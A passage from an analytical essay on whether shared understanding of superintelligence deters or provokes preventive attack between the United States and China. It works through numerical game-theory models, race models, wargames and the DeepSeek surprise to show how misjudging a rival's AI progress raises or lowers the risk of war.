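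The value of d is also fixed, although the challenger's decision to attack depends on its own hopes and fears. The leader in the game has a single p, whereas a real government has many. An intelligence agency might put the chance of Chinese awareness at 85%, a president's adviser at 40% and the head of an AI company at 10%. Only the first estimate is above the threshold, so the decision may depend on whom the president listens to.

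## Whether shared understanding deters or provokes attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the threat of sabotage to restrain the state that leads in AI. But a government will make such a threat only if it believes that a rival's superintelligence would endanger it, and the same belief gives it a reason to attack.

The newsletter Import AI describes the resulting dilemma for people who advise governments. They can explain to leaders how much powerful AI might change the world, or they can mostly avoid the subject and hope that the technology brings stability when it arrives. Import AI does not consider the case for informing leaders conclusive, although keeping them uninformed sounds indefensible.

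### The challenger's calculation

Suppose a challenger has spotted the leader's project and must decide whether to attack it. Let h be the chance that the leader will use its advantage to dominate, H the challenger's loss if it does, s the chance that an attack succeeds, and K the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. The challenger attacks if

s × h × H > K

Suppose H = 100, K = 40 and s = 0.8. The challenger then attacks if h exceeds 0.5. An unaware challenger, which sees only a foreign company with better software, sets H near zero and never attacks, however badly it thinks of the leader. Awareness therefore creates both the deterrent and the motive for attack.

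A challenger could also use covert sabotage. Suppose sabotage succeeds only 30% of the time but has a cost of just 10, because the victim may never identify the culprit. It becomes worthwhile once h exceeds 0.33 and remains better than a physical attack until h reaches 0.6. A challenger whose fears grew slowly would probably begin with sabotage, as in MAIM's escalation ladder.

With the earlier numbers, the leader bids for monopoly unless it thinks the challenger is more than 78% likely to be aware. Suppose the leader's estimate of that likelihood is accurate, an aware challenger attacks a bid with probability 0.8, and nobody attacks a leader that holds back.

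| Chance that the challenger is aware | The leader's choice | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Bids | 0% |
| 25% | Bids | 20% |
| 50% | Bids | 40% |
| 75% | Bids | 60% |
| 90% | Holds back | 0% |

As the challenger becomes more aware of the leader's AI progress, an attack becomes steadily more likely until the leader is convinced that the challenger knows. The danger then disappears. Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) have this final stage in mind, but the challenger may have to pass through the earlier stages first, and the leader may be slow to notice how much the challenger knows.

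The last row also assumes that the challenger does not mistake ordinary commercial progress for a bid.

### What leaders would have to expect

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assume rapid technical progress and examine how it would affect international politics. They identify variables that shape the pressure for preventive action and apply this framework to three scenarios. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. A later version published by RAND, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, argues that attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and lasting gains for whoever develops AGI first.

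Explosive growth removes a government's option of waiting. If a rival's economy grows only a few percentage points faster than before, the government has years to copy the technology, steal it or find allies. But when the rival's capabilities double every few months, the government may have to act before it has worked out what is happening, because an attack may no longer be possible by the time it is sure.

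However, a richer rival is not necessarily more dangerous. China could tolerate an America that had cured cancer and doubled its output, as long as Chinese nuclear weapons still deterred an American attack. A commercial loss becomes a threat to survival when the rival is expected to gain a decisive military advantage. In the calculation above, halving H from 100 to 50 is enough to prevent a physical attack, because even a challenger certain of American hostility would gain no more than the 40 that the attack costs.

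The third expectation concerns how long the advantage would last. If the challenger thinks it can catch up within a year, it would be weaker for only that year, and the leader may be too cautious to exploit its lead in that time. But if the first state to develop AGI can keep every other state from developing it, the challenger's loss is permanent.

All three beliefs are about a technology that does not yet exist, and together they come close to strategic awareness. MAIM relies on governments that hold these beliefs to threaten sabotage, but they are also the governments most likely to start a war.

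Even so, Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, though they give no number. A government would understandably hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed state. If K rises from 40 to 90, the challenger never launches a physical attack, even if it is certain that the leader means to dominate it.

A low overall probability of attack is reassuring about the risk of war, but it does not establish that MAIM works. Attacks may be unlikely because challengers expect attacking to leave them worse off, in which case a leader can ignore the threat and bid for monopoly. They may also be unlikely because leaders expect to be punished and therefore do not bid, which would mean deterrence is working.

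Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Most writing on MAIM instead considers a challenger that attacks the leader out of fear. A leader that already has AGI could be more likely to succeed in an attack, and AGI could protect it from retaliation. With s at 0.9 and K at only 15, the leader would attack a rival's project if it saw even a 17% chance that the rival would use AGI to dominate it.

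Kreps argues that the ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, so she disagrees with Burdette and Demelash about when governments should worry most. The two dangers may be connected, because a challenger that expects the leader to destroy its AI projects later has more to fear from an American monopoly, and so more reason to attack before the leader builds AGI.

### When nothing is hidden

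Fearon's commitment problem can arise even when both states are well informed, whereas the dangers discussed so far come partly from ignorance. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell traced the problem to large, rapid shifts of power. The rising state cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises once it is stronger, so the declining state has reason to fight while it still can.

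Suppose two states, a leader and a challenger, share benefits worth 100 a year for ten years, and each would have an even chance of winning a war today. A war costs each side 100 and gives the winner all the benefits, so the challenger can expect 400 from fighting (half of 1,000, less the cost). If the challenger waits, the leader will become overwhelmingly strong after the first year and let it keep only 10 a year from then on. Even if the leader gave up its entire share in the first year to prevent war, the challenger would receive only 100 + 9 × 10 = 190, less than the 400 it expects from fighting.

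The challenger therefore fights, although an even split without war would give each side 500. The leader would promise that split, because war would leave it with only 400 too. But both governments know that nothing would force the leader to keep its promise after the first year.

A smaller shift might not lead to war. If the challenger could expect to keep 40 in each year after the first, waiting would be worth as much as 460, and the leader could offer it enough to prevent war. A slower shift is also less likely to lead to war, because the leader can compensate its rival for each small loss as it occurs. Under Powell's mechanism, a sudden leap to superintelligence would carry the greatest risk of war.

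Suppose Chinese spies establish beyond doubt that the current American president has no wish to dominate China. Beijing must still consider later presidents. If it gives each of the next four administrations a 20% chance of using superintelligence to dominate, the chance that at least one does so is 59%. That is above the 50% threshold at which the challenger attacks, so China would attack despite its perfect intelligence about the current administration.

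Shared understanding could make an attack more likely, because a Chinese government with only a vague sense of superintelligence might accept an American promise of good behaviour that a better-informed one would reject.

### Whether a shared catastrophe restrains anyone

Both governments might instead hold back because they fear losing control of superintelligence. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the finance researcher David Tan argues that this fear will not restrain them. He models a race between two players who each decide when to deploy AGI, which he defines as a system that greatly surpasses humans at all economically relevant tasks. The first to deploy takes nearly everything, but if the system escapes control, both players are ruined, whichever of them built it.

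Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first, the chance of ruin is 30%, and ruin is worth −500 to each player. Deploying first is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 500 = −80. Coming second is worth −150, because the second player faces the same risk of ruin with no chance of gaining the 100. A rational player therefore deploys, although it expects to be worse off than if nobody had built AGI. If ruin is worth −5,000, deploying first is worth −1,430 and coming second is worth −1,500, so deploying first is still better by 70.

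The loss from ruin appears in both players' payoffs whichever of them deploys, so its size does not affect the choice. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. He calls the conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and shows that it widens as the potential catastrophe grows. He also expects that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not restrain players, because they leave the prize for coming first intact.

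If Tan is right, a shared fear of superintelligence is no basis for stability. His result contradicts an intuition behind mutual assured destruction, that players will restrain themselves if the shared disaster is big enough. Nuclear powers can avoid disaster if neither launches its missiles, but in Tan's race, a player that waits just lets its rival deploy.

The argument depends heavily on that assumption. In the example, suppose the rival may also wait, and let r be the chance that the rival deploys if the first player does not. Waiting is now worth −150 × r, so the first player deploys only if r exceeds 0.53. If the loss from ruin is 5,000, it deploys only if r exceeds 0.95. A worse catastrophe does make restraint more attractive, provided each government believes the other might also hold back.

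Tan distinguishes his model from the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, which describes countries that have yet to choose between caution and speed. His model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. Whether it applies to the United States and China therefore depends partly on what each believes about the other.

Tan's assumption that the winner takes all may also be wrong. If the second player could catch up, or if its nuclear weapons still protected it, coming second would not cause the loss of sovereignty that his result depends on. Tan himself proposes that players agree to share the prize, which would reduce the reward for coming first.

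Tan's other remedy is private liability. A penalty that falls only on whoever deploys unsafely does not cancel out, and he calculates that a liability of twice one player's loss from ruin would eliminate the suicide region. No court could impose this on a superpower, and he acknowledges that nobody could collect after an existential disaster. But the threat of sabotage under MAIM works similarly, because the damage falls mainly on the state that makes the bid. Tan's model is therefore a strong argument against relying on fear of lost control, but a much weaker one against relying on fear of a rival.

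He adds that verifying AI research would slow the race during development but create instability in the final "breakout" stage, when a government would most need inspections to help.

Philip Root reaches several gloomy conclusions about rivalry but a more hopeful one about shared danger. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a sequence of games. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but both states choose sabotage.

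In MAIM, states threaten sabotage so that they seldom have to carry it out, but in Root's first game they carry it out because it is in each state's interest, and both end up worse off. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which an AGI breakthrough might produce), repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is unexpected, since repetition usually helps cooperation by letting players punish a betrayal later. Perhaps it does not help here because a breakthrough that settled the contest would leave no later round for punishment.

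Finally, Root includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. These could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. This is compatible with Tan, despite the apparent contradiction, if one state's restraint reduces the danger even when the other state shows none.

In a simple game, two states each get 10 if both cooperate and 5 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 12 and its victim gets 2. Each state that chooses sabotage might also add a shared risk that lowers both payoffs by 4, because rivalry brings secrecy and haste. Sabotaging a cooperative rival would then yield 8 instead of 12, which is less than the 10 from cooperating. Cooperation would also be slightly better against a rival that sabotages (−2 against −3). In Tan's race, by contrast, the risk is the same whichever player deploys,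 so restraint does not reduce it.

The United States and China have already agreed on one shared danger. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) cites the November 2024 agreement between the countries' leaders that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. The paper describes the agreement as modest and predicts further cooperation only if diplomats work at it deliberately. The agreement also didn't set either side back in the AI race. A limit on AI development would require each government to give up a possible advantage, so it would better test whether shared fear can restrain them.

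### Lowering the stakes

Mazarr proposes "Resilient Equilibrium", an alternative to MAIM meant to make preventive attacks unnecessary and unattractive instead of threatening them. He doubts that MAIM's threats are credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the attack, which gives each side a reason to hurry.

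The first objection is more damaging to threats of physical attack than to covert sabotage, where MAIM's ladder begins. The second applies to both.

He also argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike, which made striking first pointless. MAIM instead relies on a standing threat to strike first under conditions that neither side can define clearly.

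He wants mutual promises, better intelligence, resilience and continued investment in AI. In the challenger's calculation, promises not to attack and visible restraint in using new AI capabilities would lower h, the suspected chance of domination. Stronger infrastructure and cyber defences would lower H, because a country that can withstand AI-enabled attacks has less to fear from a rival's lead. Dispersing and protecting data centres would lower s, and guaranteed retaliation would raise K.

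Some of these changes work against each other. If the United States protects its data centres well enough to cut s from 0.8 to 0.4, China never launches a physical attack, because the most it could gain is 40. But an American government that wanted a monopoly would then have little to fear from pursuing one.

Mazarr can accept this because he expects progress to be too gradual for any single bid to produce lasting dominance. He thinks that biology and strategic decision-making, for example, are too complicated for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains, and that other benefits will take years to appear because people must test discoveries and build factories. If he is right, Powell's sudden shift of power never happens, which leaves little for either side to prevent. But if progress is faster than he expects, American resilience could protect the bid that China fears most. He includes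 shock absorbers for a more sudden transition, but they are mainly designed to protect the United States, and China would have to build its own.

Frelinger and Mueller also borrow from the Cold War for their AGI Rideout strategy. In nuclear planning, a government whose forces can ride out an attack does not have to use its weapons at the first alarm. Frelinger and Mueller want an American government that fears a Chinese breakthrough to be able to wait in the same way. The United States would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve.

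The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, not to win the race or slow it down. A president who believed the country could survive coming second would have less reason to order a strike on Chinese laboratories or to cut corners on safety.

The strategy has an advantage over MAIM because it would protect the United States even if Beijing had never thought about superintelligence. If Beijing is aware of superintelligence, the strategy's effect is harder to predict, since China could see hardened data centres and new defences as preparation for a bid. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

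### Evidence from games

No government has openly attacked a rival to stop it from developing superintelligence, so researchers have turned to simulations. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game for studying when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks, military force or other hostile measures to gain a lead or keep a rival from reaching AGI first. The game is also meant to show how beliefs about the speed and direction of AI development affect players' behaviour and tolerance for risk, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

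RAND presents its lessons from the early plays of Breakwater as initial observations and hypotheses, so they do not yet settle whether shared understanding deters or provokes attack. Breakwater's question about beliefs is the right one. Comparing teams that have the same forces and intelligence but expect AGI in two years or in twenty would show how much awareness matters on its own.

Intelligence Rising is an older, similar game. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it typically lasts four to five hours and has four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. In the game, governments that fall behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader.

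The game provides some evidence that understanding the stakes does not reliably prevent war. Players know from the start that they are in a race to advanced AI, so every government in the game is more or less aware, and some leaders still keep racing until a rival attacks. But players can start a war without losing anyone they love, which probably makes K much lower in the game than it would be for a real government. The game also leaves out the case in which one government does not yet understand what the race is about.

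## Uncertainty about how far the rival has got

A government can understand what superintelligence would mean without knowing how close its rival is to building it. Poor visibility lowers d, the chance that an aware challenger detects a bid for superintelligence in time and attacks, and so weakens the threat of sabotage. But it can also lead a government to attack a project that was never a threat.

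### What spies and satellites can count

Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers gives four reasons to doubt that the United States and China can follow each other's progress closely enough for MAIM to work. The most basic is that the two governments may measure the wrong things. They can count chips, estimate computing power and photograph data centres, but AI progress also comes from new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data, none of which appear in satellite images. The visible signs are also ambiguous. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, Washington might wrongly conclude that China was racing ahead.

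Even good measurements may come too late. A laboratory might achieve a breakthrough and put it to use while a rival's intelligence service is still collecting evidence, interpreting it and persuading ministers. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff" that lasts minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks expects the decisive phase to last months, which would give spies a chance. The objection is weaker if that forecast is right, but nobody can yet check it.

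Development is also spread across many organisations. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models and several more in allied European countries, many with more than one site. This objection seems weaker than the others, because MAIM relies on hardware being concentrated, and a dozen laboratories may train their models in far fewer giant facilities. It would become serious if developers no longer needed such facilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI-assisted verification could help then, but Arnold replies that the tools do not exist and might arrive too late.

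Spying on a rival's progress can provoke the rival. A spy who can measure a model's abilities can often steal the methods behind it, so a government that catches an intruder cannot tell whether the other side was checking on its progress or trying to overtake it. A state that fears sabotage also has reason to spread false evidence that it is further behind than it is. If the rival sees through the deception, it will probably suspect that the state is more advanced than it had feared.

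### The costs of the two errors

A government watching a rival can raise a false alarm by treating a harmless project as dangerous, or it can miss a real breakthrough. We can use the earlier figures for the challenger's decision to work out the loss from each error. The challenger loses 40 whenever it attacks, and the attack succeeds 80% of the time. It loses 100 if its rival gains superintelligence and uses it to dominate. For simplicity, we assume that a rival that breaks through always uses superintelligence to dominate.

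| | The rival is about to break through | The rival's project is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Expected loss of 60 | Loss of 40 |
| Wait | Loss of 100 | No loss |

As before, the challenger attacks if it sees more than a 50% chance that the danger is real. But Arnold describes the consequences of missing a breakthrough as existential, and a government that agrees will put its loss far above 100. If it puts the loss at 400, a 12.5% chance is enough for it to attack. A government that attacked at exactly that level of suspicion would hit a harmless project seven times out of eight.

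Intelligence warnings do not solve the problem if real breakthroughs are rare. Suppose the rival is on the verge of one in only 5% of years. The challenger's analysts raise the alarm in 90% of those years, but also in 15% of the others. An alarm then has only a 24% chance of being genuine, because false alarms from the many harmless years outnumber the real ones. A government that puts its loss from a rival breakthrough at 100 will ignore this alarm, while one that puts it at 400 will attack.

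The government might do better to wait for more evidence. Suppose another month of investigation would settle whether the breakthrough is real, but there is a 30% chance that a real one would be complete by then and too late to sabotage. With the loss at 400, attacking at once has an expected loss of about 59 and waiting has an expected loss of 49, so the government should wait. If that chance is 60%, the expected loss from waiting rises to 69 and the government should attack now, even though the alarm is still probably false. Fast progress therefore encourages early attack even if the evidence is no more convincing.

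Each side can also fear that the other will attack out of fear. An American government that knows its project is harmless may still expect China to mistake it for a threat, and may strike first to protect itself. Chinese leaders can foresee this, which gives them a reason to strike even earlier.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that governments would be so quick to attack. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. States also seem unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

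Their first reason for reassurance depends on leaders not yet understanding what superintelligence could do, and that may change. If a government's leaders come to understand this before its spies learn how to measure progress towards superintelligence, the risk of a mistaken attack rises.

### The DeepSeek surprise

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in many steps before it answers. R1 cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure. Its developers partly credited better algorithms, which a count of chips and data centres does not measure.

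DeepSeek's release shocked financial markets and the technology industry. AI Frontiers quotes a report in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading American developers. The Cipher Brief inferred that the intelligence agencies had not warned the officials about DeepSeek's progress. This is plausible, but it is also possible that an agency reported the progress and the officials did not read the report.

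Much of the evidence was public beforehand. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and, in December, a technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1. Officials who had not absorbed this public information would have gained little from more spies in Chinese laboratories.

American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, so DeepSeek's R1 did not put China ahead. Yet its release still shapes American opinion. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writes that many people are "still living in the DeepSeek shock". They accept that Chinese models score lower but suspect that China has an advantage the tests do not capture. Qian attributes this suspicion to anxiety about losing, which leads people to seize on any evidence that confirms their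 fear.

The United States thus seems to have made both kinds of error over R1. Officials did not expect the model, and many Americans then took it as a sign that China was about to win. Neither error led to an attack, because few people in 2025 thought R1 threatened national survival.

### How large the gap is

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 range from almost nothing to most of a year, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI measures how long ago American models reached the level of the best Chinese one, using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. That lag has averaged seven months since 2023 and has ranged from four to 14 months. Inc. Russia reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight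 months behind.

Other analysts compare models' scores directly. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes a similar result from Bloomberg Intelligence, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on a set of tests called LiveBench and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in which the leading American model has 65 points and the leading Chinese one has 47, a gap of 28%.

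A Chinese official who reads the LiveBench scores and an American official who reads the Artificial Analysis ranking could therefore hold opposite views of the race, even if neither has secret information. A test that all the best models do well on may hide large differences in their ability to solve harder problems. The same page cites an Epoch AI estimate of a six to seven month gap between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which is close to the longer-run average and fits poorly with near parity.

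A gap measured in months is still ambiguous. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models at intervals, so there is rarely an American model with exactly the same score as a given Chinese one. Suppose American models scored 150 in January and 156 in July, and a Chinese model scores 153 in October. China is then nine months behind if measured from the January model, but three if measured from the July model. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives an estimate of six months, and scaling01 prefers a method of this kind.

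Epoch AI's figures support two estimates of how far the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, trail the best closed models. Since January 2026, the average gap has been four months, or eight points on Epoch AI's index. But Epoch AI also calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points take nearly seven months. The two estimates can both be correct because progress has not been steady, but a government could choose between them depending on whether it wanted to look reassuring or alarming.

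All these estimates describe where China stands while it can learn from American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also puts China six to seven months behind, but estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States closely. Chinese developers can train their systems on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved, use the same training material, read researchers' blog posts and steal secrets. The American government would overestimate China's independent ability if it judged that ability by the seven-month gap.

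### What remains inside the laboratories

Public tests cover models that companies have released or shown to outsiders. The model that would matter in a bid for superintelligence is a company's best internal one, which may be much more capable.

Longer delays before release would make the public record less informative. Suppose American companies release each model as soon as they finish it, and Chinese models trail by seven months. If the Americans then hold each model back for six months of safety tests, the visible gap falls to one month, although the true gap is still seven. Because China would seem to have caught up, its leaders might relax, or American politicians might demand faster progress. ChinaTalk expects such delays to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. The visible gap would then slowly reopen, and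 observers could mistake this for a sudden American advance.

Rival states find it even harder to tell how much AI research is done by AI. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as MAIM's red line, and Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-reinforcing progress may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI engineers. Foreign governments have to rely largely on the companies' own figures for the share of research done by AI. The companies decide what counts towards that share, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. A company has reason to report a high share if it wants to attract investors, and a low one if it fears regulation or an attack on its data centres.

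Satellites might detect a new data centre, but they could not show whether humans or AI systems were choosing the experiments run there. Under MAIM, a rival would have to work out which before deciding whether to attack.

### Which side is easier to observe

Arnold thinks China can probably place a spy in an American laboratory more easily than the United States can place one in a Chinese laboratory. Security is very lax at even the largest American laboratories, and an open society limits how far the government can monitor employees and visitors. The Chinese state faces far fewer such limits, and leading Chinese companies have close ties to the government and must assist it on demand.

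Chinese companies increasingly publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, which helps the United States judge their progress. Foreign analysts can run such a model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as they like, without having to trust the developer's claims or worry that it will cut off their access. These tests show only the minimum that the company can do, because analysts can't tell from the weights how many chips it owns, what it is training now or whether it has kept a better model for itself.

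Analysts can't use published work to judge companies that don't publish. If the Chinese government ever wanted a monopoly on superintelligence, it would presumably stop its best laboratory from giving models away. American analysts might notice that the releases had stopped, but they would lose their best source just when they needed it. Companies can also stop publishing to make money, so analysts wouldn't know which reason explained the change.

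China may be losing some of its ability to see how far American AI has progressed. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic announced stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and American developers now obscure the reasoning their models go through before answering. The developers want to stop competitors from copying their models. But a Chinese laboratory that questions an American model millions of times also learns a good deal about its abilities, so the same defences make American progress harder for China to judge.

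If Arnold is right, China can see American progress more clearly than the United States can see Chinese progress. This helps deterrence while the United States leads, because the state that is behind has the greater need to know when to act. But if China took the lead, the United States would have trouble telling when to act. Even while it leads, the United States may be unwilling to slow down, however far ahead it seems, if it cannot rule out a secret Chinese breakthrough. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer.

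### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI, and its results suggest that seeing more of each other's progress would not necessarily make both governments safer.

Each team in the model has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

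With two teams, the model gives three rules for how much safety each chooses, up to the maximum of 1:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose μ / 2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x / (1 + e).
- If both capabilities are public, the stronger team chooses its lead divided by e.

Suppose enmity is 1, μ is 2, and the stronger team has a capability of 1.2 against its rival's 1.0. If capabilities are public, the weaker team can reach a score of 1.0 by abandoning safety. The stronger team can then keep a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger one chooses 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. But if the rival's capability is only 0.1, private information is more dangerous. The stronger team still chooses 0.6 because it doesn't know how weak its rival is, whereas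 with public information it would see that it can win with complete safety.

Which effect matters more depends on how often the teams turn out to be close and how much they dislike losing. The formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might have:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Neither capability known | Each knows its own | Both capabilities public |
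|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. A team that does not know whether it is ahead has little idea whether cutting corners will help, so it is reluctant to take the risk. In these examples, private knowledge is safer than public knowledge between bitter enemies, but the order can reverse when there is less enmity. Roussel and colleagues cite the model for the idea that knowing too much about a rival increases the risk of catastrophe. That is accurate for fierce rivals but too simple as a general rule.

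The case of complete ignorance is also the least useful to governments. Armstrong and colleagues defend it by arguing that AI teams know their own resources but not how hard the problem is or which route will solve it. That was a reasonable description of the field in 2013, but it is harder to apply to companies that now test their models constantly and can compare them with their competitors'.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one assumption in the earlier model, that the team with the higher score always wins. They let the weaker team win through luck and used a number, m, for how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the stronger team has a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10.

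Luck weakens the temptation to cut corners, since a state that gives up safety gets only a slightly better chance of winning. This matters most when capabilities are public and close, because the temptation is otherwise greatest there. In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m, which is higher when luck matters less, is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of identifying weak competitors outweighs the danger of revealing close ones.

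They suggest that m is low in the early stages of research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and rises as the goal becomes clearer. During 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required. Openness would therefore help early in an AI race but do harm near the end, if the states are bitter enemies. This is awkward for MAIM, which depends most on a clear view of a rival's progress in the final stage.

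Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases, including South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which did not set off a race because rivals did not know how advanced it was. When the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American programme that he had been in no hurry to complete. These cases fit the model but do not test it. Secrecy that prevents a race also leaves rivals unable to deter the programme.

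The model's most important assumption is that both states know and agree on m, which measures how decisive a small lead would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest an extension in which each state has private information about m, so that one might cut corners because it thinks its rival believes a small lead would be decisive. Differences in strategic awareness could have a similar effect. If US officials thought their Chinese counterparts expected a small lead to be decisive, they might lower US safety standards even if they were wrong about what the Chinese expected.

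*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, adds that a state that is behind sometimes holds back. If it is not very capable, or the rivals are only moderately hostile, it uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

### When the rival can attack

In these models, a state can respond to bad news about its rival only by cutting corners on its own project, because it cannot attack the rival's. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) studied what happens when a state can attack, and found that transparency keeps the peace.

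In their theory, a state decides whether to make a military investment that would shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the decision perfectly, the rival would attack preventively before the investment took effect, so the state does not invest. If the rival might not notice, the state is tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, sometimes against a state that was not arming.

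Better judgment cannot remove these mistakes while the investment remains hidden. If the rival never attacked without proof, the state could safely arm in secret and would do so. If the state never armed, the rival would have no reason to attack. Neither situation can last, so the state sometimes arms and the rival sometimes attacks. In a simple version of this argument, the state arms just often enough to keep the rival's suspicion at the level where attacking and waiting are equally attractive.

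With a loss of 100 from missing a breakthrough, that level is 50% for a physical attack, so half of all physical attacks made without proof would hit a harmless project. The earlier threshold for covert sabotage was 33%, so two-thirds of such sabotage would be mistaken. A state has less reason to wait for good evidence when it has less to lose from using a weapon. Each action on MAIM's lower rungs may therefore be safer than an air strike but more likely to hit a harmless project.

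Debs and Monteiro disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about transparency mainly because the states in the two models have different choices. In a race that neither side can leave, learning that a rival is close only pushes a state to take more risks. If a state can choose not to arm and its rival can punish it for arming, visibility makes the threat of punishment effective. If the United States and China could each see that they were only weeks apart, they might make fewer mistaken attacks but also do less safety testing.

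The part of Debs and Monteiro's theory in which visibility keeps the peace also depends on a state deciding to arm. They distinguish deliberate military investment from shifts of power that result from ordinary economic growth, which a state cannot as easily forgo. American AI progress has features of both. Companies would continue to improve their models even if no official wanted a monopoly, so there might be no government decision for China to deter, even if it could see every step. Washington would have to restrain its own companies before visibility could keep the peace.

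*Peaceful Uncertainty* offers a partial counterargument to the view that hidden progress leads to war. Standard models of preventive war assume that states can foresee a coming shift of power. If states must instead estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, and keep revising the estimate, war still occurs but is less common than those models predict. A government that is unsure whether its rival will soon surge ahead has less reason to fight now than one that is certain it will. In Debs and Monteiro's model, however, the rival fears a deliberate, hidden investment, which past capabilities may not reveal. Chinese leaders who expected American AI to continue on its published trend might be willing to wait, but those who suspected a secret project would have little reason to trust that trend.

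## What nuclear history shows about misjudging a rival

Governments in the early nuclear age also had to guess how far a rival had progressed on a weapon that could decide the balance of power. Archives have since opened, so historians can compare what leaders believed with what was true. The best-known episodes show how governments came to misjudge each other, but not how often they do, because these episodes are famous for serious mistakes.

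### The German bomb

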